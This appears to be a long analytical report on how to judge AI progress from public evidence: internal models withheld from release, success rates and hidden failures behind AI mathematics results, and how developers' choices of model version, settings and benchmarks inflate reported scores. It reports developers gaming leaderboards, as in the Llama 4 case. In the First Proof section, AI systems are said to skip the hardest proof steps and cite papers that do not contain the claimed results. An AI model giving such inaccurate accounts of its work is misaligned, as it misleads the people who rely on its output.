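Developers can benefit when people believe they are holding back something extraordinary. By September, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and had to convince investors that their businesses were growing fast. Developers have also been secretive about models that were nowhere near AGI. One example is GPT-2, which later models have far surpassed. TheBlaze reports that in 2019 OpenAI called it too risky for general release because people could use it to mass-produce propaganda.

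Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September to warn about AI, rejected this explanation in a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Coxon wrote that the fear inside the companies was "not a marketing stunt" and that senior people often sounded calmer in public than in private. This is some evidence that the fear is sincere, but people can sincerely fear future systems without having a much stronger system today. Anthropic also described Model 2 modestly, telling Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release, which fits poorly with an attempt to create excitement.

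Outsiders cannot check claims about unreleased models. The people who described the unreleased models to Axios were unnamed, and "far more powerful" could mean a lead of weeks or of a year. Developers also withhold models that disappointed them, so an unreleased model is not necessarily impressive. And if almost any public result is compatible with a stronger model in reserve, a forecaster who assumes one exists has no way to discover a mistake.

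Forecasters who update on hearing that the companies have strong unreleased models may also be counting the same evidence twice. Unreleased models produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and many of OpenAI's mathematical results, and forecasters have already updated on those.

Most importantly for AGI dates, a stable lag, like a constant exaggeration, shifts a trend without changing its slope, so outsiders will misjudge the rate of improvement only if the lag changes. If it grows from one month to five over a year, they will see eight months of progress in twelve and underestimate the speed by a third. This error could become serious if companies start to reserve their best models for internal use.

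Public data seem to have captured at least one major change in the pace of AI progress. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong posts, points out that Anthropic's models began improving about twice as fast in late 2025, and that this is visible in Epoch AI's public capability index without any data on internal models. Many forecasters in the AI Digest survey also overestimated secrecy around the Cybench cybersecurity test.

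### What developers could disclose

OpenAI and Anthropic have recently published part of the data outsiders would need to judge what their models can do. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training. Pachocki acknowledged that this would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but judged common safety measures more urgent. Anthropic's chief science officer then released Anthropic's record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), and noted that companies rarely share such data.

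OpenAI's record of pretraining loss covers 13 models, all measured on the same text, so the company could not choose a different test for each. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. They plotted one internal model but left it out of the calculation, so the acceleration does not depend on it.

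Even internal data can be hard to interpret. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), another LessWrong contributor argues that OpenAI had struggled with pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated improvements at once. If so, public information already largely explained the jump, and the recent pace may not last. Loss also doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by trial and error. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on overall capability.

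To measure the lag, outsiders would need to know when each major model first became available inside the company, including models it never released. They would also need to test the internal models on new, difficult tasks and be free to publish any results. If the gap between internal and public models were widening, forecasters would be justified in expecting faster progress than the public trend suggests. A constant gap would justify moving forecast dates earlier only by the length of the lag.

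Testers could separate the gains from better models from those due to better elicitation by scoring each model twice, once with a fixed budget and set of tools and once with the best set-up they could find. They would need to retest older models in the same way, because tools that appeared after a model's release might raise its score too.

Developers have good reason to keep details of dangerous findings secret for a time. They could still deposit a dated description of the work, including how many attempts it took, with an outside body and agree to publish it once the affected systems were safe. Forecasters would learn the details late, but they could then check whether earlier hints of undisclosed capabilities had been accurate.

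## How many failures lie behind AI's announced successes in mathematics

Outsiders have worked out how many attempts, including failures, lay behind some of AI's successes in mathematics. Since January 2026, developers and independent testers have published success rates from under 1 percent to 70 percent on research problems. Most of that variation comes from which problems they chose, how much computing they allowed and what they counted as a success.

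### Solutions that already existed

A success rate is only right if someone has counted the successes correctly, which OpenAI failed to do in October 2025. Kevin Weil, its vice president for science, wrote on X that "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdös problems". The correct count of open problems solved was zero, because the model had only found answers that were already on the internet, as *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025) explains. Weil deleted the post.

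Others soon made the same mistake. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs the main online catalogue of Erdős problems, and a problem he lists as open may have a forgotten solution. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted an AI proof of problem 333 on Christmas morning. Barreto believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in 1977.

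In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind reported using Gemini to go through 700 conjectures that Bloom listed as open. The team solved four and found existing solutions to nine more, so its success rate on problems that were really open was about 0.6 percent. Counting all 13 as discoveries would have more than tripled that rate.

The same month, Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven released a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, the database showed a success rate of 1 to 2 percent, with the successes concentrated among the easier problems. The database can't include failures that people never shared, so the rate across all attempts may have been lower. But the prompts may have caused some of the failures. Barreto and a friend, Liam Price, found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that nobody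 knew the answer, and did better when they led it to believe the problem was easier than it was.

A second DeepMind team announced in May that its best agent had resolved "9 of 353 open Erdős problems" for a few hundred dollars per problem. That is a success rate of 2.5 percent, so if each problem attempted cost $300, each success cost about $12,000 including the failures. Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the 353 items were formal statements, some of them parts or variants of the same problem. The nine resolved statements came from seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously settled.

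### First Proof

Open problems are awkward tests because nobody knows in advance how hard they are, or whether they have a solution. A group of mathematicians avoided this by using questions they had answered in their own research but not yet published. In February, *First Proof* (2026) listed ten of these questions. The group posted the encrypted answers online, and anyone could try the questions before the answers were released about a week later. The organisers set no rules about human help and did not grade the results.

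OpenAI tried all ten First Proof problems with an unreleased model and published every attempt, so readers could count its failures. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI judged that at least five of the ten proofs were probably correct. It had at first believed that its proof of another problem was correct, but changed its mind after comments from the organisers and other mathematicians.

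However, five out of ten is not a success rate per attempt, because OpenAI's staff picked the best of a few attempts for some problems and sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy. The model was also still in training. It solved two problems at the start and at least three more as training continued, so the published set combines the best work of several versions.

For the second batch, the organisers ran all the tests themselves. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected ten problems from different fields of mathematics, each with a human proof of at most eight pages that had never appeared online. They tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses, programs that call public models many times. Academic teams built the harnesses, one team from ETH Zurich and Aarhus, one from UCLA and one from Princeton. Each system had 24 hours to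 answer all ten problems without human help.

The systems produced 39 solutions instead of 40 because of a technical fault. Thirty expert referees graded them double-blind, much as a journal would, with two or three referees for each solution. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. At least one solution passed for seven of the ten problems. For two others, the best solution needed major revisions, and on the last, in metric geometry, no system made substantial progress.

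The figure of seven counts every problem that at least one of the four systems solved. Combining their results probably made little difference, because Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that the best single system got six or seven basically right. The selection of problems worked against the AI systems, because the problems' authors first tried their questions on several weaker models, and the organisers dropped two questions that turned out to follow from existing papers. If the systems had solved both, the result would have been nine out of twelve, or 75 percent instead of 70.

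The success rate was much higher than on Erdős problems mainly because every question had a short proof that an expert had recently found. The seventh problem took experts only a few hours to solve, although the sixth took four or five months. Three systems solved the second problem by adapting a published proof of a closely related result, and referees complained that the systems had not properly credited it. So the test measured how well AI can prove things that specialists have just managed to prove. Proving such results is a large part of ordinary mathematical research, but it is much easier than settling a question on which specialists are stuck.

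The organisers published all the costs, so readers can calculate the cost per success, including failures. Running all ten problems cost $117 with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and $4,799 with the UCLA harness, the most expensive system. The four systems together cost about $9,100, or $1,300 for each of the seven problems solved.

### OpenAI's ten results of August 2026

OpenAI gave readers much less information when it released its ten advances on 1 August. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that OpenAI did not disclose how many. Ten successes would be a 50 percent success rate if OpenAI had tried 20 problems and 1 percent if it had tried 1,000.

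OpenAI also calculated the $2,000 cost from the prices of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because the new model, Astra, was not yet on sale. Adamczewski and Bloom later found that Astra cost nearly twice as much to run. The ten solutions would therefore have cost almost $4,000, or about $400 each, which is still very cheap if there were few failures.

Mathematicians also disputed how much of the work was new. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports complaints about two of the most exciting results. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said the result on packing spheres in high dimensions relied on an argument from a 2016 paper of his, and that OpenAI had presented the argument as its own. The main step in a result about infinite groups combined ideas from papers from 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge thought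 OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit those ideas in the paper, but criticized the company for leaving them out of its publicity. OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates. It also reworded its claim that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade.

The dispute affects how surprising the proofs should be, but not whether they are correct, since a computer had checked them. A forecaster who hears that experts have been stuck for ten years will assume that a weak system had almost no chance. If the main ideas were already in recent papers and only needed combining, a weak system had a better chance, so the success is weaker evidence that the system is strong. Still, no mathematician had combined them. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the AI's argument "creative and at the same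 time elementary".

### FrontierMath Erdős

eWeek's article had suggested that the next credible test would be a set of open problems, fixed in advance, on which every failure counted. Epoch AI published one on 1 September. For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom went through the 652 Erdős problems that were still open and chose those that seemed most interesting and difficult. A human who solved any of them could expect to publish the solution in a high-level journal. The final list had 68 conjectures covering 65 problems.

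Each AI model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. The models had no human help or internet access, but could search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. To succeed, a model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. A program designed to resist cheating then verified the proof.

A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68 problems, or 3 percent. It disproved a conjecture about infinite graphs (problem 74) for $218 and proved one about the prime factors of sums (problem 126) for $247. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, resolved none, and neither did Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or 5.1. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) concludes that AI breakthroughs on problems of this standard are "real but still fairly uncommon".

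With so few successes, the percentages are imprecise. A score of two out of 68 is compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4 to 10 percent, and a score of zero with a rate of up to about 4 percent. The scores alone therefore barely distinguish Astra from the other four.

The result also depended on the budget. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI measured its spending at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol. The real prices were nearly twice as high, so Epoch AI later recalculated every cost and counted only solutions that cost under $300. This excluded a $405 disproof of problem 1, which Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. With a limit of $500, Astra would have scored 3 out of 68.

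Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets and different set-ups. The results do not count towards the benchmark score because these conditions varied, but they show how much luck was involved. Astra resolved five conjectures at least once across the benchmark run and the later attempts.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of cheapest success |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 |
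| Problem 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| Problem 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| Problem 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| Problem 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others that Astra tried more than once | 0 of 172 | – |

Astra could solve two of the problems reliably and three some of the time, and had little or no chance on most of the rest. If it had the same 3 percent chance on every attempt, it would almost never solve one problem six times out of six. The repeated successes also make it much more likely that Astra really was better than the other four models, which had all failed on the two problems it solved every time.

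The simplest best-of-n calculation doesn't account for this uneven difficulty, because it assumes that all attempts are equally likely to succeed. More attempts raised Astra's total from two conjectures to five, but the 172 attempts on the other 56 all failed. A developer with a much larger budget might therefore find fewer extra solutions than the calculation predicts.

The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per conjecture resolved. That includes repeat attempts at problems Astra had already solved, so a more careful search would have cost less. In the benchmark run alone, the figure was about $10,000. But someone who counted only the cheapest successful attempt for each conjecture could truthfully say that the five solutions took less than $1,600 of computing.

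The benchmark may also understate what AI can do. A model could find a correct argument but exhaust its budget before it finishes writing the proof in Lean. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May, its proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines because it also had to prove a deep result that Lean's library lacked.

Bloom could include only open problems, which also lowered the score. He estimates that AI had already solved three to five Erdős problems of this standard by August. If he had chosen by the same standard at the start of the year, the list would have had 71 to 73 conjectures, and AI would have resolved five to seven of them (7 to 10 percent) by the end of the benchmark run. However, different models produced those earlier solutions, and nobody outside the companies knows how many attempts they needed.

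### OpenAI's 4,000 problems

OpenAI began to disclose more about its failures in September, when it solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize question about whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's statement that it had tried its model on all the open Millennium problems "and a few other high-impact problems". Six Millennium problems were open at the time, and the model solved one. The effort used about 10,000 AI agents and cost millions of dollars, according to TechSpot, so this success rate applies only to very large budgets.

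The October release was much larger, with 372 groups of results from about 4,000 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI classed 63 percent of the 372 as full solutions and another 27 percent as solutions to special cases. There was a complete proof in Lean for 42 percent. The success rate therefore depends on whether special cases count and whether a Lean proof is required.

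| What counts as a success | Approximate number | Share of 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Any result in the release | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution or a special case | 335 | 8.4% |
| A full solution | 234 | 5.9% |
| A result with a complete Lean proof | 156 | 3.9% |

The last figure will rise if OpenAI adds more Lean proofs, as it says it will. Within four days of the release, the company had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Some of the successes depend on each other. For example, the proof that no algorithm can tell, for any given polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions relies on two other new results in the release.

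With a count this large, chance has little effect on the success rate. A system that succeeded on 1 percent of such problems would produce about 40 results from 4,000 and almost never 372. A forecaster who accepts OpenAI's count therefore no longer has to guess how many attempts failed.

The choice of problems is a much greater source of uncertainty. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier reported a success rate of 45 percent on another set. The 4,000 problems may have been harder, so the drop to 9.3 percent does not show that the model got worse. The rate could also differ on problems that someone else picked. The release included solutions to 90 of the 500 problems that AI had ranked as the most important in mathematics. If the model tried all 500, it solved 18 percent of them, about twice its overall rate.

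Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that OpenAI said most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. If so, people did not guide the model step by step, but a prompt can still contain a useful hint. OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, so outsiders cannot check how the model was prompted for the other 362.

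The average result used as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. This average covers the results, not the more than 3,600 problems without one. If each of those took three hours too, the total comes to about 32 hours for every result and 51 hours for every full solution. The failures may have taken longer, as they did in Epoch AI's test, where every failed attempt ran until the money was gone. (At least one of the biggest results, a major step towards the Riemann hypothesis, did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure and probably took far more computing.)

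### Whether AI can solve open problems, and how often

AI can now solve some famous open problems. In November, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis. That month, Anthropic and then OpenAI also released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem, as Aaronson reported on his blog. OpenAI solved what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimisation. On 2 December, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory, according to Radar Digital.

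These proofs still do not show how often AI succeeds. A forecaster who wants to know how AI would do on a typical research problem has to rely on the counted tests, the latest of which dates from October.

Those counts may already be out of date. OpenAI's attempt on the Millennium problems in early September failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but Claude and Alpöge had a proof by November. A failure is therefore good evidence of what a particular model can do with a particular budget, but it only weakly predicts what AI will be able to do a few months later.

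A success rate of 3 or 6 percent may also be more impressive than it sounds. Mathematicians had not solved these problems, and nobody has measured how often a mathematician would succeed on the same list in a few days. The closest human baseline comes from Bloom's catalogue. Over the 20 months to August 2025, when AI had contributed little, 111 problems moved from open to solved, including some for which people had only found an old proof. That is about five or six a month for everyone who worked on them combined. OpenAI's model produced about 234 full solutions in one release, although the two sets of problems are not equally hard.

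A low success rate matters less when Lean can reject the wrong proofs. The solutions in First Proof were written in ordinary mathematical prose, so thirty experts had to judge which were correct. They found that the AI systems often wrote out the routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes citing papers that did not contain the claimed result. Someone using these systems without expert referees would have to find such gaps alone.

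### Why the rates do not form a trend

It is tempting to line up the published success rates by date and look for a trend.

| Date (2026) | Who ran the test | Problems | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Google DeepMind | 700 Erdős problems listed as open | 0.6% |
| January | Various people, in the attempts database | Erdős problems | 1–2% |
| May | Google DeepMind | 353 Erdős statements in formal language | 2.5% |
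| June | First Proof | 10 solved but unpublished problems | 70%, by at least one of four systems |
| September | Epoch AI | 68 of the hardest open Erdős problems | 3% for the best model |
| October | OpenAI | About 4,000 open problems | 9.3%, or 5.9% for full solutions |

The models, problems and budgets all changed from one row of the table to the next, so comparing any two rows doesn't show how much AI improved. If the rows did form a trend, AI would have become 28 times better at mathematics between May and June and then lost nearly all of that gain by September.

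Changing the mix of problems can greatly change a model's score, even if the model stays the same. A model that solves 20 percent of easy open problems and 1 percent of hard ones will score 10.5 percent on a list that is half easy and 2.9 percent on a list that is one tenth easy. Somebody who saw only the two scores might conclude that one model was more than three times as good as another.

The success rate on open problems can fall even while AI improves, because each solution removes a problem from the list. Suppose a model solves 60 of 1,000 open problems, or 6 percent. Its successor could solve 90 of the original 1,000, including the same 60. Since those 60 are no longer open, the successor solves only 30 of the remaining 940, or 3.2 percent. Forecasters who expect a rising success rate on open problems could mistake the drop for a slowdown.

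The best evidence of change comes from running different models on the same problems under the same conditions. FrontierMath Erdős did this for five models, and only the newest solved anything. To measure a trend, Epoch AI would have to keep testing new models on the original 68 conjectures with the same budget, and deal with solutions leaking into training data. Adamczewski and Bloom propose to drop any conjecture that someone resolved before a model's training ended and to compare all the models on those that remain. This would prevent leaks from affecting the scores, but the list would get harder each time, so Epoch AI would have to recalculate the older models' scores on the shortened list.

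### What a full log of attempts would settle

A full log would list every problem a developer gave a model, including abandoned ones, and record when and why someone chose each one. For each attempt, it would give the model version, the prompt, the tools, the cost, any human help and the outcome. Outsiders could then calculate the success rate for each kind of problem and the real cost of a success. They could also see whether OpenAI's rate fell from 45 to 9.3 percent because the problems were harder or because it spent less on each one.

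If OpenAI fixed its list of 4,000 problems before the model tried any of them, 9.3 percent is a fair success rate for that list. If staff added problems that looked promising after seeing early results, or dropped some that were going badly, the rate would be too high. A dated log that recorded each problem before the first attempt would rule out such changes.

The failures would also make a good test for later models. If OpenAI released the list of more than 3,600 problems for which it published no result in October, anyone could measure how many the next model solves. They would also have to rerun the old model because, as with the questions in *Humanity's Last Exam*, some of its failures were probably due to chance.

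A log could not show how much of a solution was already in the literature. Mathematicians had to read the August proofs closely to trace their ideas to earlier papers, and Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even experts can find it hard to tell a new idea from a rearrangement of old ones. A log would also cover only the problems that somebody chose to give a model. First Proof and FrontierMath Erdős both used questions that people had already stated precisely, but much of a mathematician's work is finding the right question. Abouzaid and colleagues say they have no concrete proposal yet for testing whether AI can find such questions.

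## How much developers' choices raise reported benchmark scores

Published benchmark scores, like solved problems, are selected from a larger set of results that outsiders seldom see. Developers choose which version of a model to report, which settings to run it with and which benchmarks to show. There is evidence on how much each choice raises scores, but it is much more precise for some choices than for others.

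### Which version to report

The best evidence on versions comes from Chatbot Arena, the ranking on which large companies privately tested many variants. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. LMArena, the organisation that runs the site, turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that also rates players in games and sports. It gives each AI model i a strength βᵢ and assumes that model i beats model j with probability

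1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ))

LMArena estimates the model strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them into points. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another wins 64 percent of their contests, and one with a 10-point lead wins just over 51 percent. The method can compare two models that have never been matched directly through opponents they have in common.

The method assumes that the votes are a fair sample of how each model performs. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that private testing breaks this assumption, because a developer could test many versions and publish only the highest score. Between January and March 2025, they collected 5,864 contests and asked the anonymous models who their developers were. They traced 27 private versions on the main leaderboard to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon, but none to an academic laboratory.

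These counts are approximate, since models can be wrong about who made them. Meta was also preparing more than one Llama 4 model at the time, so the 27 versions may not all have been candidates for the same place on the leaderboard. (Singh and several co-authors work at Cohere, a developer that competes on Chatbot Arena. They began asking questions after noticing that their own model appeared in fewer contests than its rivals.)

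If 27 versions are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the highest score will on average be two standard deviations too high. Singh and colleagues submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names, and the copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points. If that is the usual 95 percent margin, the standard deviation is about 11 points. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* describes a simulation with 3,000 votes in which the best of 50 identical versions scored about 11 points too high, which implies a smaller standard deviation of about 5. The table gives the average inflation for both standard deviations.

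| Equally good versions tested | Inflation with LMArena's noise | Inflation with the noise in Cohere's test |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 points | 9 points |
| 10 | 8 points | 16 points |
| 27 | 10 points | 21 points |
| 50 | 11 points | 24 points |

An extra 10 or 20 points hardly changes how often a model wins, but it can noticeably improve its rank. Four other models ranked between two identical copies of a Cohere model. Singh and colleagues suggest limiting each developer to about three private versions at a time, which would cut the inflation from luck by more than half compared with testing 27 versions.

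Their own simulations produced much larger gains. The main text reports a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions, but a summary in the same paper reports about 100 points from testing only 10. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, LMArena objected that the result depended on how much variation the researchers had assumed and that it mixed luck with real differences between versions.

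This objection is sound. For the best of 20 versions to score 50 points above their average, the scores must have a standard deviation of about 27 points. If luck contributes a standard deviation of 11 points, it accounts for only about a sixth of the variance, and so about 8 of the 50 points. The other 42 come from picking a version that visitors actually prefer.

Versions of one model can differ by that much. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger Cohere model, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1059 and 1097. That gap is about twice as large as chance would typically produce, so some of it was probably real. (They describe these scores as the extreme ends of what they observed, so the typical gap may have been smaller.)

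### LMArena's defence

LMArena correctly pointed out that the margins of error for Cohere's identical copies overlapped, so the test gave no evidence that they differed. This does not answer the main criticism, because a developer that can always keep the higher of two scores will gain on average even when only chance separates them.

LMArena also denied favouring some developers. It wrote that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for. It said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as it had for xAI or OpenAI. This is a fair reply to Cohere's complaint about its own treatment, although LMArena also promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several versions, which suggests that the earlier rules were not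 clear enough. Equal access matters less to a forecaster. It makes comparisons between new models fairer, but a new model whose developer picked the luckiest version will still look too strong against older models whose scores have settled.

LMArena's strongest argument is that the effect of luck on a score shrinks as new votes arrive. Suppose a score is 10 points too high after 3,000 votes. If the model collects another 3,000 and all votes count equally, the excess falls to about 5 points. However, most of the publicity comes at release, before many new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 public models they examined had almost stopped appearing in contests, so they would gain few new votes and any remaining excess would stay in their scores. LMArena has since said it will mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive, but only if the developer tested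 more than ten versions at once.

LMArena also argued that helping developers find the version people like best is part of a benchmark's purpose. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, it welcomed any testing that brings models closer to what millions of people prefer. This is reasonable for people who want a pleasant chatbot, but forecasters need to know whether a version that scores higher on Chatbot Arena is also more capable elsewhere.

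Tuning a model for the Chatbot Arena leaderboard could distort its score far more than picking a lucky version. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, with 0, 30 and 70 percent of the training examples taken from Chatbot Arena. On 500 difficult questions from the site, these versions beat a rival model 23.5, 42.7 and 49.9 percent of the time. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the version with no Arena data did best, with 66.5 percent against 64.4 and 65.9. LMArena, which runs the site, objected that an AI judge, not human visitors, had graded the answers. If the gain did carry over to visitors' votes, it would add about 200 points to the model's Arena score, ten times as much as picking the luckiest of 27 versions could add.

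### Llama 4

Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 is the clearest known case of a developer using a specially chosen version of a model on a leaderboard. Its Maverick model reached second place on Chatbot Arena, which surprised users because they did not find it that good. Meta had "optimized" the leaderboard version "for conversationality", and it differed slightly from the released one. Maverick then dropped to 32nd place, according to the website remio.

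A fall of thirty places is too large to be due to luck. In Cohere's tests, four models scored within 17 points of each other and nine within 38, or roughly one model every four points. If models were spaced similarly near the top, falling thirty places would mean a drop of more than 100 points.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later said that the problem went beyond Chatbot Arena. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports on an interview he gave to the Financial Times as he left to found his own company. He said "Results were fudged a little bit", explaining that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun did not lead that team and was on bad terms with the company, so he may not have known every detail, but his account fits what outsiders had already discovered about Maverick.

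A developer can make a model look more general than it is by reporting scores from a different version on each benchmark. Suppose one version scores 80 percent on conversation and 60 percent on programming, and another scores 60 and 80. If the developer publishes the better score for each, readers will expect a model that averages 80 percent, but each version averages 70. The published scores would be fair if the developer sold both versions together, with a program that sent each question to the right one. Otherwise they are especially misleading for AGI forecasts, which depend on how many kinds of work a single system can do.

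In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) treat Llama 4 as a warning sign, but concede that widespread intentional misconduct would be hard or impossible to prove. Llama 4 shows that choosing which version of a model to test can have a large effect on reported scores, but one notorious case cannot show how large the effect usually is.

### Which settings to run

A developer can also raise a score by giving the same model more computing power, more attempts or better tools. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, for example, it reported a score of about 25 percent on FrontierMath, a benchmark run by Epoch AI. No earlier model had scored more than 2 percent. OpenAI had run o3 with an unusually large amount of computing power. It released the model in April 2025, and in Epoch AI's first test o3 scored about 10 percent.

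Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, better tools or a different subset of the problems in its own test. The released o3 also differed from the announced version, because OpenAI had adapted it for speed and everyday use. The highest score o3 reached in any of Epoch AI's tests was about 18.7 percent, so at least part of the initial gap probably came from how the testers ran the model.

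Comparing the odds of a correct answer gives a rough estimate of how many months of progress the gap represents. The odds were 1 to 3 in OpenAI's test and 1 to 9 in Epoch AI's first test, a threefold difference. In roughly the first eight months after o3's release, the best score in Epoch AI's tests rose from 18.7 to 40.7 percent, which also roughly tripled the odds. By this measure, OpenAI's figure was about eight months ahead of the first outside result and about three months ahead of the best outside result for o3.

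Even the lower figure was a big advance. Going from 2 to 10 percent raises the odds of a correct answer more than fivefold, and going from 2 to 25 percent raises them about sixteenfold. But anyone who compared o3's score at a very high computing budget with older models' scores at ordinary budgets would have credited a better model with some of the gain that came from extra computing.

OpenAI's ties to FrontierMath made its score on the benchmark harder to trust. According to Branford and Kraft, OpenAI paid for the benchmark, had access to most of its problems, and agreed with Epoch AI to keep their partnership secret until o3 was announced. OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Branford and Kraft argue that such a deal undermines the conditions for a trustworthy test.

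The gap between the two scores does not show that OpenAI broke its promise. If o3 had learned the answers in training, it would probably have done better in Epoch AI's tests as well, at least on the problems that both tests included. The gap doesn't rule out a leak either, because a leak could have raised both scores. To detect one, a tester would have to compare o3's results on problems OpenAI had seen with its results on equally difficult problems it had not.

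By Todd's count, the best FrontierMath score is now at least 94 percent, so whether o3's score was really 10, 19 or 25 percent matters little for judging what AI can do now. The dispute is still useful for measuring how far a developer's announced score can exceed an outsider's result.

High-budget settings help show the most a model can do, but readers may assume that customers will get the same results at an ordinary price. Shared benchmark names can hide such differences. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026), a survey of public results from August 2026, warns that developers sometimes use the same name for tests they run with different software, and that successive versions of the programming benchmark Terminal-Bench are not directly comparable.

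### Which benchmarks to show

A developer that reports every score on its chosen benchmarks can still mislead readers by choosing benchmarks that suit its model. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024), Roque and colleagues studied methods for predicting how quantities such as sales or temperatures will change. They found that by picking four datasets, someone could make 46 percent of the methods look like the best, and 77 percent look like one of the top three.

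Developers of large general models probably have less freedom, because a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, estimated a single number for each model's capability. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, predictions from that number explained an average of 71 percent of the variation in scores.

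There were exceptions. Anthropic's Claude models tended to do better than predicted at programming and worse at working out where a photograph was taken, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. Either company could make its models look more capable than they were by reporting only the tests on which they did better than predicted.

But a missing score may have an innocent explanation. Agarwal and Jain found that the leading developers no longer report MMLU, MATH-500 (a mathematics test) or HumanEval (a programming test). The best models were so close to full marks that the scores barely distinguished them. Dropping such a benchmark conceals little, and continuing to report it can be more misleading. Sarvam-105B, an Indian model, scored 98.6 percent on MATH-500 and 90.6 percent on MMLU, but 11.2 percent on *Humanity's Last Exam* with tools, compared with 64.7 percent for Claude Opus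 5. The first two scores alone would give a reader little idea of that gap.

Missing scores can also hide a model's strengths. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on SWE-bench Pro, a demanding test of software engineering, but Anthropic published no scores for three other programming benchmarks that Agarwal and Jain examined. Someone who relied on those three would not have known that Claude was competitive.

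Agarwal and Jain add that developers may leave out a score because of cost or strategy, and that public records seldom show which. A missing score is a reason for suspicion if the developer reported the benchmark for its previous model, rivals still report it, and it still has room for improvement (unlike a benchmark on which every leading model already scores above 95 percent).

### Epoch AI's test for gaming

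Ho and colleagues used their measure of capability to test whether developers' favourite benchmarks flatter their models. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on how far its capability C exceeds the benchmark's difficulty D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

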